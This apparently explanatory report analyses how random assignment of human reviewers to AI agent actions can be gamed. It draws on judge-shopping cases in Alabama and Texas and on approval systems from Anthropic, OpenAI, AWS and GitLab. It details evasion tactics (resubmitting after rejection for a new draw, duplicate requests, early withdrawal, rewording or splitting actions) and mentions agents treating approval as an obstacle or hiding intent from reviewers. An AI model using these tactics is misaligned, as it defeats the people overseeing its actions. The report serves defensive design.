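# Gaming the random assignment of human reviewers to AI actions

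## How human reviewers are drawn at random for AI actions

Under human approval, an AI system may propose a step, such as deleting files, sending a payment or publishing a document, but may not carry it out until a person agrees. Each such step is an *action*, and the *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the AI system and wants its actions approved. Most systems that work this way today are AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands on a computer for long stretches with little supervision.

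An organisation with several people available to approve AI actions must decide who reviews each one. It can let the operator choose, let the reviewers choose, follow a fixed rota, or select someone at random. A random selection is called a *reviewer draw*, and the people it selects from are the *reviewer pool*. The draw is meant to stop anyone from steering a dangerous action to a *lenient reviewer*, one who is more likely than colleagues to approve an action that should be rejected.

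Researchers have written little about randomly assigning human reviewers to AI actions, so most of the evidence on how such a draw might fail comes from courts, patent offices, clinical trials and academic conferences. These have long assigned cases, applications, patients and papers by rule or at random, and people have found ways to game many of their methods.

### Why it matters who reviews

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest published test of people reviewing AI actions. It comes from Anthropic, which offers an automated replacement for these reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, the study replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in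 a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an engineer with a live database would. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot distinguish habitually strict people from those who happened to be paying attention. It does show that the same task gets very different scrutiny depending on when the request arrives.

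A simple example shows what differences between reviewers do to the odds. Take a pool of ten reviewers and one particular harmful action. One reviewer would approve it with probability 0.6, and each of the other nine with probability 0.05. (The numbers are invented.) A fair draw selects each reviewer with probability 1/10, so the chance of approval is

(1/10 × 0.6) + (9/10 × 0.05) = 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.105.

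An operator who could pick the reviewer would have a 0.6 chance of getting an action through, nearly six times the chance under a fair draw. Over a thousand actions of this kind, reviewers drawn fairly would let through about 105, and the one lenient reviewer would account for 60 of them. Anyone trying to defeat the draw is therefore mostly trying to get that reviewer assigned.

### The steps of a review

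The draw itself is one step among eight, and an attacker can defeat it at any of them.

1. The AI system forms the action. In doing so it settles what counts as one step, and a task broken into pieces may contain no single piece that looks worth refusing. In the automated reviewer that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, a chain of joined commands counts as one action for this reason.

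2. The AI system or the operator describes the action and classifies it by type and risk. The class decides whether a human looks at it at all, and often which humans. A misleading description can do its damage here, before the draw takes place. A *submission freeze* fixes the content and description before the software draws a reviewer. It prevents anyone from tailoring the request to the person drawn, though it cannot make the description true.

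3. The operator, or a standing rule, chooses the pool. Payments might go to finance staff and database changes to database engineers. Courts face the same choice: Navratil, in *Practice of the case allocation system in Hungary*, reports that courts without specialised judges tend to assign cases by lot, while courts with specialists use a two-step method. If the class of an action leads to a pool of one person, the draw that follows is a formality.

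4. The software draws a name. The selection has to be random in fact, and outsiders need some means of checking that it was. It also needs *allocation concealment*: nobody who influences what the AI system submits, or when, may know who comes next.

5. The software notifies the reviewer, who may be asleep or on leave. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a time limit after which the request passes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. If the software picks that second reviewer at random, the hand-over is a *redraw*, a new random selection for an action that already had a reviewer. Anyone who can cause delays can then cause redraws.

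6. The reviewer decides, using whatever the request contains. Advice on the contents conflicts. AWS recommends including the agent's own reasoning, along with an impact assessment and the history of what it has done so far. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer, because the agent could generate persuasive rationalisations. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. That result concerns a model and may not carry over to people, but a human reader is open to persuasion too.

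7. The software records the decision. AWS asks for the reviewer's identity, the rationale and the time. A draw needs a fuller log, covering who was in the pool, whom the software selected and which requests the operator withdrew. A list of final decisions looks the same whether or not someone discarded several draws on the way.

8. After a rejection, the AI system may submit again. A *same-reviewer rule* returns the resubmitted action to whoever reviewed it first. Without one, each attempt brings a fresh draw and another chance of reaching the lenient reviewer. A *related-action rule*, modelled on the rules by which courts keep related cases together, sends connected actions to one reviewer as well.

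### What random assignment gives, and what it does not

American federal courts assign cases by lot. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, their policy-making body, strengthened its random-assignment policy for lawsuits that seek to block or compel state or federal government measures. Its secretary, Judge Robert J. Conrad Jr., explained in U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) that random assignment deters *judge shopping*, or manoeuvring to get a preferred judge or avoid a disfavoured one. He added that it deters assignment based on a judge's perceived merits or abilities, and supports impartiality and public confidence. *Constitutional Case Assignment* (Macfarlane, 2024) quotes an older decision, *Tripp v. Executive Office of the President* (2000), which adds that a random system spreads cases equally among the judges.

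The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee warns against lawyers picking judges and equally against judges picking cases, because a judge who seeks out a case may appear to have a stake in it. At least one product for reviewing AI output allows the equivalent of both. Its documentation page, *Review queue*, describes a shared list from which any reviewer in the pool may take an item, and an interface where the submitter may name the reviewer.

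Drawing reviewers at random can let through more harmful actions than assigning them by ability. If an organisation knew which of the ten reviewers was lenient, it could send the harmful action to one of the other nine and cut the chance of approval from 0.105 to 0.05. A random draw makes sense when the organisation does not know who is lenient, or does not trust whoever would choose the reviewer.

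Random assignment also helps the organisation identify lenient reviewers. Every reviewer gets a similar mix of actions over time, so a lasting difference in approval rates reflects the reviewers and not their caseloads. However, the difference can take a long time to show. Suppose one action in a hundred resembles the harmful one in the example and everybody approves all the rest. Out of 1,000 actions, a strict reviewer would reject about nine or ten and the lenient reviewer about four, and chance could easily hide or produce a gap of that size. Planted test actions with a known right answer, like the one in Anthropic's study, would expose the difference much sooner.

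Drawing reviewers at random does not make any of them stricter. If all ten people in the pool behaved like Anthropic's testers, the dangerous command would go through about 86% of the time no matter who was drawn. More careful reviewers, or fewer and better requests, would lower that rate.

Courts don't treat random assignment as indispensable either. Macfarlane reviewed hundreds of local rules and orders and found that federal district courts often assign cases in other ways, and a federal appeals court held in 2013 that parties have no due process right to a randomly assigned judge. The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ) asks for objective criteria fixed in advance and an assignment decision that someone can review. A published rota could meet that standard and would stop court officials from choosing the judge, but a litigant who knew the rota could time a filing to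 get a preferred judge. Software that can submit a request at any moment could exploit a rota more easily than a litigant can.

*Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (Van Tatenhove, 2024) advises courts to put their assignment practices in public rules and orders instead of internal plans. An organisation could likewise publish how it forms its pool of reviewers and draws from it, while keeping the next reviewer's name secret.

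### The two possible attackers

The AI system and its operator have different means of defeating a draw, because they have different information and control different steps.

An AI system has access to its task, its tools and the text of any refusals it receives. It controls the content, wording and timing of a request, and whether to try again. It ordinarily has no list of reviewers and cannot alter the pool unless the operator has given it that access. An agent can try to game the review without having a hostile goal. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, point out that training an agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. They monitor for attempts to game the reviewer and stop the agent after repeated denials. An outsider can also act through the AI system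 by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, but gains only the agent's own means of influence.

The operator knows the staff and may have their schedules and past decisions. It usually sets the risk classes, the membership of the pool and the exemptions. It may also be able to order an *override*, an official decision that sets aside or replaces the result of a draw. Ordinary software includes some of these powers as convenience features. For instance, GitHub's *Managing code review settings for your team* explains how an administrator can exclude certain colleagues from review assignments.

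In the ten-reviewer example, an operator who excused five of the nine strict reviewers as busy would leave a pool of five. This would raise the chance of approval from 0.105 to 0.16, even though every draw would still be fair.

Operators also weaken controls out of impatience. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff did much the same.

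Hiding the next reviewer's identity from the AI system protects against only one of the two attackers, the AI system itself. To protect against the operator, someone else has to maintain the reviewer pool and run the draw, and the operator must not be able to edit the log.

### Current practice

Most documented approval systems for AI agents have no pool of reviewers to draw from. According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent, Codex, sends approval requests by default to the user running the session, so the operator is also the reviewer.

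Companies differ more in how much they ask reviewers to look at. AWS recommends three tiers: low-risk, reversible actions proceed automatically; medium-risk actions proceed and the operator is notified; and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* explains that sending every action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

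In 2026 the largest developers began to replace the human approver with a second AI system. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it needs no permission. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent reads the request and a condensed record of the session, then approves or denies the action and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer route or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end Codex's turn.

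Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, each of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

Auto-review approved about 99% of the requests it received, a higher rate than Claude Code's users, and still caught 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of leniency when most requests are harmless. The developers do not present the system as a guarantee. Testers misled it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intent, since such a model could submit a request that looks benign.

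In August, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands, most of which paid testers had approved. In a smaller test on 52 real cases of overreach, an earlier version missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

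The shift has also reached code review, where a colleague traditionally approves proposed changes before they join the main code. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* maintained that developers would always make the final decision to merge. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) announced that its AI reviewer's approval can count toward the number of approvals a project requires. Administrators must enable the feature and can limit it to particular files.

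When a single automated reviewer checks every action, an attacker can't seek out a lenient reviewer, but the same blind spots apply to every action. Automated review also makes it more practical to draw human reviewers at random. Few organisations would interrupt randomly chosen colleagues 720 times for every 10,000 actions, but three interruptions would be easy to manage.

No publicly documented system appears to draw a human reviewer at random for each AI action, though a brief web search cannot rule one out, and a company could run one without publishing it. Some products are partly similar. SAS's *The need for AI safeguards with human in the loop systems* (2025) describes "random" stops, but these select which runs of an AI system a person will check, not which person checks them. GitHub can assign human reviewers to code automatically, but it does so by rotation or workload.

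The nearest match is the "reviewer roulette" at GitLab, another company that hosts software projects. According to GitLab's *Code Review Guidelines*, a bot identifies which areas of the code a change touches and randomly picks a reviewer and a maintainer for each. It skips people who are away or at their limit, and favours people who have signalled they want more work. As long as the branch name (the label for the line of work that contains the change) stays the same, the bot picks the same people unless someone is away, so it works much like a same-reviewer rule.

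GitLab built the roulette as a convenience for authors. Its original proposal, *Reviewer roulette via Danger*, let the author of a change make the final choice of reviewer and suggested random names for authors without a strong opinion. Under the guidelines, authors should override the pick if they think someone else is a better fit.

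## Submitting again after a rejection: the Alabama judge-shopping case

The 0.105 chance of approval in the ten-reviewer example assumes a single request. Unless repeat requests go back to the same reviewer, whoever submits the harmful action can keep resubmitting it until it reaches the lenient one, even if every draw is fair. A litigant can do the same by dropping a lawsuit and refiling it in the hope of getting a different judge.

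In 2023 a panel of three federal judges concluded that lawyers in Alabama had attempted this in 2022. The panel had questioned all 39 lawyers involved under oath, so the record covers what they said to one another as well as what they filed.

### Three lawsuits against one law

On 8 April 2022 Alabama's governor signed a law making it a felony to provide puberty blockers, hormones or surgery to minors for gender transition. The law was due to take effect a month later. Two teams of lawyers from advocacy groups and law firms had spent nearly two years preparing rival challenges, and both wanted a court to block the law before then. *Final Report of Inquiry* (Proctor, Watkins and Beaverstock, 2023) reconstructs what the teams did.

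One team filed *Ladinsky v. Ivey* that same Friday in the Northern District of Alabama, one of the state's three federal trial courts. The other filed *Walker v. Marshall* on Monday 11 April in the Middle District. The *Walker* team wanted Judge Myron Thompson, who had ruled for transgender plaintiffs before, and marked its case as related to one of his closed cases. The court drew Chief Judge Emily Marks instead. She asked why *Walker* should not move to the Northern District, where *Ladinsky* was pending, and the lawyers agreed to the transfer.

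By then *Ladinsky* had reached Judge Annemarie Axon, whom the lawyers considered a good draw, and they expected *Walker* to go to her too. On Friday 15 April the Northern District drew Judge Liles Burke for *Walker*. At 4:41 that afternoon Axon transferred *Ladinsky* to Burke, citing "efficiency and judicial economy". Burke had done nothing except schedule a meeting for Monday morning when the *Walker* team dismissed its case at 6:24 and the *Ladinsky* team followed at 6:33.

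On Saturday the two teams discussed filing a replacement suit together, but the call ended in shouting and the *Walker* team dropped out. The *Ladinsky* lawyers worked through the weekend and told a reporter that they would refile. On Tuesday 19 April they filed *Eknes-Tucker v. Ivey* in the Middle District. The same lawyers signed the suit and it challenged the same law, but every plaintiff was new. The court drew Judge Austin Huffaker. A day later he reassigned the case to Burke, who heard it as a visiting judge in the Middle District.

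| Date (2022) | Case | Judge | How the judge got the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | *Ladinsky* | Anna Manasco | Random draw |
| 11 April | *Ladinsky* | Staci Cornelius | Random draw after Manasco stepped aside |
| 12 April | *Walker* | Emily Marks | Random draw |
| 14 April | *Ladinsky* | Annemarie Axon | Random draw, because the parties did not all accept Cornelius, a magistrate judge |
| 15 April | *Walker* | Liles Burke | Random draw after the move to the Northern District |
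| 15 April | *Ladinsky* | Liles Burke | Order by Axon |
| 19–20 April | *Eknes-Tucker* | Austin Huffaker | Random draw |
| 20 April | *Eknes-Tucker* | Liles Burke | Order by Huffaker |

Courts made six random draws within ten days for challenges to one law, and only one selected Burke. He got all three cases because two other judges sent him theirs.

The lawyers had misjudged Burke. After three days of hearings, he blocked the ban on puberty blockers and hormones, giving the plaintiffs the emergency relief they had wanted from the start.

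### The inquiry and the sanctions

On 18 April, before the third suit, Burke wrote that the two dismissals could look like judge shopping and had his order sent to the chief judge of each federal district in Alabama. The chief judges set up the panel, which began work in May. It held five hearings, collected written declarations, and barred each lawyer from hearing the others testify.

The separate accounts added details missing from the court filings. Shannon Minter, a lawyer on the *Ladinsky* side, had suggested dismissal to a colleague, Asaf Orr, within minutes of Axon's order. Orr warned him that it might look like judge shopping. Someone proposed asking the court to reconsider the transfer, but Burke would have ruled on that request, and the lawyers worried that he would realize they did not want him. One lawyer recalled Melody Eagan, a local member of the team, saying there was zero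 chance that Burke would block the law. When the group discussed refiling in another division of the Northern District, Eagan told them that Burke did not get cases from that division.

Several lawyers testified that they chose new plaintiffs because using the old ones would have looked like judge shopping. Some also said that the new plaintiffs' homes were a reason to file in the Middle District, but Proctor and colleagues note that four of the seven lived in the Northern District. The panel gave most weight to the timing. Both teams had been hurrying to stop the law before it took effect, yet both dropped their cases within two hours of learning that Burke had them.

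The panel released most of the 39 lawyers for lack of evidence that they had meant to get around the draw, and found that the remaining eleven had committed misconduct. It referred the matter to Burke, the judge the lawyers had tried to avoid, to decide the penalties. In a 230-page order, *Boe v. Marshall* (US District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025), Burke publicly reprimanded Eagan and her colleague Jeffrey Doss, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. He also reprimanded Carl Charles of the *Walker* team and fined him $5,000, for misleading the panel rather than for judge-shopping. Charles had repeatedly denied calling Judge Thompson's chambers, and corrected himself shortly after the panel read out his phone number. Burke did not sanction the other eight.

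Prosecutors later charged Charles with making a false statement. He pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Indicted for False Statement in Judge Shopping Probe* (2025). A court had dismissed the charge by June 2026. Arnold's *Ala. Judge Shopping Case Dismissed, But Docs Sealed For Year* (2026) reports that the motion behind the dismissal will stay sealed for a year.

All three sanctioned lawyers appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama. The latest entry in Law360's case summary, *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al*, is from January 2026, when two of them again urged the court to throw out the sanctions. The summary listed no ruling as of early May 2026.

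### The lawyers' defence

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets plaintiffs dismiss a case by filing a notice, without permission or explanation, if the other side has not yet answered the complaint or asked for summary judgment. Alabama had done neither by the evening of 15 April, so both teams were entitled to dismiss their cases.

Seven law professors told the Eleventh Circuit that federal law does not forbid judge shopping, and that the sanctions could deter lawyers, especially those who work without pay. The sanctioned lawyers accuse the judges of trying to "rewrite" the rules. Their argument has some force because lawyers nearly always have an opinion about their judge. If a bad opinion can turn a lawful dismissal into misconduct, few dismissals are entirely safe from sanctions.

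The panel replied that even if dismissal ends a court's power over a case, the court keeps its power over the lawyers. Under that view, Rule 41 determines whether a case is over, but not whether the lawyers may be punished for how they ended it. The Eleventh Circuit has not yet ruled on whether the panel is right.

The lawyers also argued that they were trying to restore a random assignment, because Axon's order had moved *Ladinsky* from a randomly drawn judge to another. Eagan and Doss testified that the Northern District's practice was to join related cases before the judge who had the earlier one, in this case *Ladinsky*. Instead, *Ladinsky* went to the judge with the later case, and the lawyers got no notice or chance to respond. Some of them suspected that Burke had asked for it. None of them knew that Axon was four days into a criminal trial that she expected to last more than two weeks.

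Doss added that the team had filed in the Northern District even though it knew from the beginning that it might draw Burke. He said they chose the Middle District the next time because a Northern District judge might have sent the new suit back to Burke as a related case, again without a draw.

Proctor and colleagues answered that Burke had received *Walker* by an ordinary random draw, and that the rule favouring the earlier case applies when overlapping suits are in different districts. They also had testimony suggesting that the lawyers did not simply want a randomly assigned judge. Every lawyer who testified about the dismissals admitted that Burke's perceived views were a factor. Eagan could not say whether she would have dismissed *Ladinsky* if Axon had sent it to a judge the team rated highly.

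That testimony makes the panel's conclusion the more convincing one. Even so, the lawyers were right that nobody had explained the transfer to them, and one sentence about Axon's trial would have removed the main reason for suspicion. When an organisation moves an AI action from one human reviewer to another, it should record the specific reason at the time.

### What repeated requests do to the odds

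An AI agent can try for a different reviewer far more times than the Alabama lawyers could try for a different judge, because it only has to send another request, while they needed new clients and a weekend of work for one more attempt.

In the ten-reviewer example, a harmful action fails with probability 0.895 on each fresh draw. If the draws and decisions are independent, it fails *k* times in a row with probability 0.895^*k*, so the chance that at least one of *k* requests succeeds is

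1 − 0.895^*k*.

A same-reviewer rule changes the calculation, because the software draws only once. If the reviewer judges each request afresh, the lenient reviewer (probability 0.6 of approving each time) and the nine strict ones (0.05 each) give

(1/10)(1 − 0.4^*k*) + (9/10)(1 − 0.95^*k*).

If the reviewer's first rejection is final, further requests add nothing.

| Requests | New draw each time | Same reviewer, judging afresh | First rejection final |
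|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 28% | 22% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 43% | 30% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 67% | 46% | 10.5% |

A same-reviewer rule on its own still lets a harmful action through 46% of the time after ten requests. Most of that risk, 36 percentage points, comes from cases in which a strict reviewer mistakenly approved the action once in ten attempts.

Real reviewers would probably do better than that column shows, because they remember what they rejected. They could also do worse if repeated requests tire them. The testers in Anthropic's study refused less often late in a session, though the prompts they saw were not repeated requests for one action.

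Making the first rejection final also has a drawback, since some rejections are mistakes. An appeal can correct them, but it matters how many reviewers must approve. If the appeal goes to one other reviewer, drawn at random from the remaining nine, whose approval is enough, a harmful action's overall chance of approval rises from 10.5% to about 20%, much as if there were no rule. If two of the other reviewers must both approve, it rises only to about 11%. A harmless action that each of them would approve 95% of the time would still win its appeal about 90% of the time.

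### Withdrawing early and filing several copies

The Alabama lawyers withdrew after they saw who the judge was and before he had ruled on anything. Someone who did this with AI actions would never get a rejection, so a rule that sends resubmissions to the same reviewer only after a rejection would never apply. The rule has to apply from the time the software draws the reviewer.

A simpler version of this tactic is to file several identical requests at once, see who gets each one, and keep only the most promising. If the software draws a reviewer separately for each copy, the chance that at least one of *k* copies reaches the lenient reviewer is 1 − 0.9^*k*, or 41% with five copies and 65% with ten. If the software avoids giving anyone two copies, one of ten copies is certain to reach the lenient reviewer. An operator running many agents in parallel might produce duplicates by accident.

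Both methods depend on knowing who the reviewer is before the decision. Courts name the judge on the public docket, but approval software can withhold the reviewer's name until the decision is made. The submitter could still leave all the copies in place and wait for one approval, which gives the same odds as drawing a new reviewer each time. To prevent that, the software should combine matching pending requests and send them to one reviewer as a single item.

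### Returning a request to its first reviewer

Within a day, Huffaker reassigned the third filing to a judge who had presided over a related case, so the lawyers gained nothing from the new draw. He relied on the court's general authority to manage its cases and make such reassignments.

Jennifer Levi, one of the two lawyers who decided where to refile, testified that a new suit in the Northern District ran a high risk of going back to Burke. The team moved to a neighbouring court instead, and the plan failed only because Burke could sit there too. An organisation with separate reviewer pools for payments and databases would face the same problem if an action rejected in one pool were resubmitted through the other. The action should return to its first reviewer, or at least arrive with that reviewer's decision attached.

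The rule makes the first draw more important, because an operator who happens to get a lenient reviewer keeps that reviewer for every later version of the action, and any flaw in the original assignment lasts. The organisation also needs to settle in advance who takes both requests when two related ones already have different reviewers. The *Ladinsky* lawyers believed that the judge with the earlier case would take both. The panel disagreed about the rule, and the confusion gave the lawyers much of their defence. A published rule that related actions go to whoever was drawn first, with a named procedure for absences, would leave less to argue about.

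### Disclosing and counting earlier attempts

The standard cover sheet for a federal civil suit has a section for related cases, but the instructions quoted by Proctor and colleagues refer to *pending* cases. The lawyers had dismissed both earlier suits four days before they filed the third, so the instructions did not clearly require them to list either one. The courts could connect the third suit to the earlier two because Burke had circulated his order and Eagan had announced the plan to the press.

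An organisation reviewing AI actions can avoid relying on the submitter's honesty by having its software automatically attach each request's history, including earlier versions, reviewers' reasons and any withdrawals. The AI agent should not write this history itself, because it might word it to persuade the reviewers. For appeals, the new reviewers might record a provisional decision before they see the earlier one, so that they do not simply defer to it.

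Rule 41 also limits repeated dismissals. If a plaintiff has already dismissed a suit over a claim, a second dismissal of the same claim by notice counts as a final decision against that plaintiff. The limit had no effect in Alabama because each team dismissed only once and the replacement suit had new plaintiffs with no earlier dismissals.

A limit on AI requests should therefore apply to each action rather than each agent, so that starting a new session doesn't reset it. It should also count withdrawn requests. A limit of three requests per action, similar to the cap on consecutive denials in OpenAI's Codex, would hold the harmful action's chance of approval in the example to 28%, even if a reviewer were drawn at random for each request. Adding a same-reviewer rule would lower that to 22%.

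### Punishing attempts

Courts have punished judge shopping for decades. Proctor and colleagues cite *In re Fieger* (1999), in which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld a sanction that a three-judge panel had imposed on a lawyer. The Alabama proceedings show how much time and work such punishment can take. The penalties came almost three years after the filings, after 39 people had testified, and were still under appeal a year later.

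Much of that effort went into proving intent, because the dismissals were themselves lawful. An organisation can avoid having to prove intent by making it a breach of its own rules to resubmit a rejected action to a new reviewer without disclosing the rejection, whatever the motive. It can then stop the agent or suspend its access within seconds.

A penalty is much less certain to discourage an AI agent from trying again. Eagan and Doss had professional reputations to lose, and an agent has no obvious equivalent. Penalties make more sense for the operator, who can change how the agent behaves after a refusal and may be the one asking it to retry. The Alabama case also suggests that the reviewer someone tried to avoid should not set the penalty, because the lawyers could hardly be expected to feel that Burke had judged them fairly, though he may have.

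### Telling an honest revision from a retry

Many resubmissions are what the reviewer wanted. Suppose a reviewer rejects a request to delete 10,000 files because no backup exists. The agent makes a backup, cuts the list to 200 files that nobody has opened for years, and asks again. The new request would have a different effect, and it answers the objection. If the agent instead resubmits the original request with a more reassuring explanation, it has changed only the description of the action.

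The comparison works only if reviewers give reasons for rejecting an action. It also explains why the third Alabama suit looked so unlike a revision. Burke had raised no objection for the lawyers to fix, and they still wanted the same law blocked. They changed the plaintiffs and the court, and testified that they did so partly to keep up appearances and partly to avoid returning to Burke.

Some requests will be hard to classify as honest revisions or retries, such as when an agent reduces a deletion from 10,000 files to 9,000. A same-reviewer rule makes these easier to handle because both kinds go back to the first reviewer, ideally with the changes marked, so nobody has to classify a request before assigning it. An honest agent loses little because that reviewer already knows the problem, and an agent that is retrying doesn't get a new random draw. The organisation needs to tell the two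 apart only when deciding whether to count the request against a limit.

Records of withdrawals can reveal a pattern that no single request would. The panel in effect asked Eagan whether she would have dismissed the case under a different judge, and she did not know. An organisation can answer that question about an operator by comparing withdrawals across reviewers. In another invented example, an operator's 1,000 requests are spread evenly over ten reviewers. The operator withdraws two of the 100 requests assigned to each of nine reviewers, but twenty of the 100 assigned to the tenth. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, and the operator would have to explain it. The test needs a log that the operator cannot edit and enough requests for the pattern to show.

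### Recognising a reworded action

All of these defences fail if the software treats a resubmitted action as a new one. A clerk who compared the plaintiffs' names would have found no match between *Ladinsky* and *Eknes-Tucker*. The cases resembled each other in the law they challenged, the order they asked for and the lawyers who filed them.

The equivalent for AI actions is to compare the effects of requests rather than their wording. The software can record what each request would change, such as the files, the account, or the recipient and amount of a payment, and look for earlier requests that would have changed the same thing. Where possible, it should get these details from the command rather than from the agent's description. For example, an agent could delete a customer table with a direct command, with a script, or by setting the data to expire at midnight, and a text comparison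 might not match any of these requests to the others.

Matching can also be too broad. If every request that touches a database counts as a version of the last one, one reviewer gets them all. That reviewer becomes overloaded, and the organisation loses most of the benefit of drawing reviewers at random.

The software does not have to be perfect, especially if the organisation acts on what it catches. Suppose it recognises 80% of resubmissions and keeps them rejected, while the rest are randomly assigned again. Over ten requests, the harmful action succeeds about 26% of the time, compared with 67% without the software. If the first recognised resubmission also stops the agent until a person investigates, the figure falls to about 13%, close to the 10.5% for a single request.

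These figures assume that the software misses resubmissions at random. If it regularly misses one kind, such as deletions carried out by a script, an agent that happens to resubmit in that form gets a new random assignment every time.

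## Choosing the pool: single-judge court divisions in Texas

A random draw can select only from the people in the pool, so someone who can choose the pool may not need to interfere with the draw. The Alabama lawyers had to abandon one case and prepare another to try for a different judge, but in parts of Texas a plaintiff can be sure of the judge from the first filing without breaking any rule.

### How the courthouse determines the judge

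Federal law lets each district court with more than one judge divide its work through its own rules and orders. Many districts are large, and their courts split them into divisions with separate courthouses. Some courts draw the judge for each case from the whole district. Others draw only from the judges who take cases in the division where the plaintiff filed, so if one judge takes all of that division's cases, that judge is certain to be assigned.

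The Northern District of Texas has both large and small pools of judges. The shares below come from the court orders that Macfarlane collected and from *Divergent responses to judge-shopping claims paint a disturbing picture*, an article on the legal news site Law Dork.

| Division | Who gets new civil cases (2022–2024) |
|---|---|
| Dallas | Nine judges, none with more than 12% |
| Fort Worth | Reed O'Connor 45%, other judges the rest |
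| Lubbock, Abilene and San Angelo | Wes Hendrix 67%, Sam Cummings 33% |
| Wichita Falls | Reed O'Connor 100% (85% before September 2022) |
| Amarillo | Matthew Kacsmaryk 100% (95% before September 2022) |

A plaintiff who wants Judge O'Connor has a 45% chance of getting him in Fort Worth and is certain to get him in Wichita Falls. Texas is the best-known example, but Anderson and Gugliuzza (2024), in *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment “Policy”*, write that many federal courts around the country send all or practically all cases to a single judge.

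### Patent suits in Waco

Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, joined the federal bench in September 2018 as the only district judge in Waco, a division of the Western District of Texas. He openly invited patent owners to sue there. Waco had received ten patent cases in total before he arrived, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Patent Cases Filed in Waco, Texas No Longer Automatically Assigned to Judge Alan Albright*. The firm put his share of the patent cases filed over the three years to July 2022 at close to 29%. By then he had 866 of the district's 906 open patent cases, according to Winston & Strawn's *New Policy Impacts Patent Case Assignments Filed in Waco* (2022).

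Two senators complained to Chief Justice John Roberts in 2021, and he called for a study of how courts assign patent cases. On 25 July 2022 the district's chief judge, Orlando Garcia, ordered the clerk to assign new Waco patent suits at random among twelve judges across the district. Albright was one of the twelve, so a patent owner who filed in Waco now had about an 8% chance of getting him.

The order was narrow. Albright kept the cases he already had, and judges could still pass cases to one another by mutual consent. Macfarlane points out that the order did not cover non-patent cases in Waco or the district's three other single-judge divisions.

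The random draw also nearly ended within four months. On 15 November Garcia, who was about to step down as chief judge, signed a general order on workloads that appeared to give Albright every case in Waco again. His successor, Alia Moses, restored the random draw on 16 December, according to *WDTX* (2022) by the Texas law firm Naman Howell. Garcia's order may have been an oversight, of a kind that is easy to repeat in software, where an administrator who updates one routing rule can cancel another without noticing.

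Moses renewed the random draw in 2024 with an updated list of twelve judges. By June 2026 Albright was no longer the leading patent judge even in his own district (Kass 2026, *Will WDTX Remain A Patent Fixture Without Albright?*). The draw is the obvious explanation, since it cut his share of new Waco patent suits to about a twelfth.

Albright has since left the bench, and his departure showed another problem with relying on one person. In September the chief judge cancelled the trial dates in Albright's former cases while the court looked for judges to take them (Davis, 2026, *Trial Dates Vacated In Former Albright Cases, Schedules Stay*).

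### Suits against government policy

Plaintiffs have also used single-judge divisions to challenge national policy. The Texas Tribune traced the practice to the last years of the Obama administration, when Texas began filing suits where it was almost guaranteed a conservative judge. O'Connor was the only dependable choice then. Donald Trump later appointed judges in seven single-judge divisions in Texas, which gave Attorney General Ken Paxton many more to choose from when he sued the Biden administration. Private groups filed in the same divisions. In 2023 Kacsmaryk ruled for opponents of abortion who had challenged federal approval of the drug mifepristone, though a higher court suspended his ruling on the original approval.

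The Judicial Conference responded to suits like these with a policy in March 2024. It advises courts to draw the judge from the whole district when a civil suit seeks to block or compel statewide enforcement of a state law or nationwide enforcement of a federal one, where "law" includes rules, regulations, policies and executive orders. Critics objected that the policy seemed to focus on political cases and leave out patents and bankruptcy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024). The guidance Van Tatenhove sent courts three days after the policy covered patents and other civil cases, but not bankruptcy or criminal cases.

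The guidance gives courts three ways to avoid a predictable judge. They can draw a judge from the whole district for every case, do so only for certain types of case, or have the judge in a single-judge division share cases with judges elsewhere. The guidance also covers a plaintiff who files a modest local suit, gets the local judge and then asks for a nationwide order. If the plaintiff changes the request within thirty days, or before the case has moved far, the judge should send the case back for a district-wide draw.

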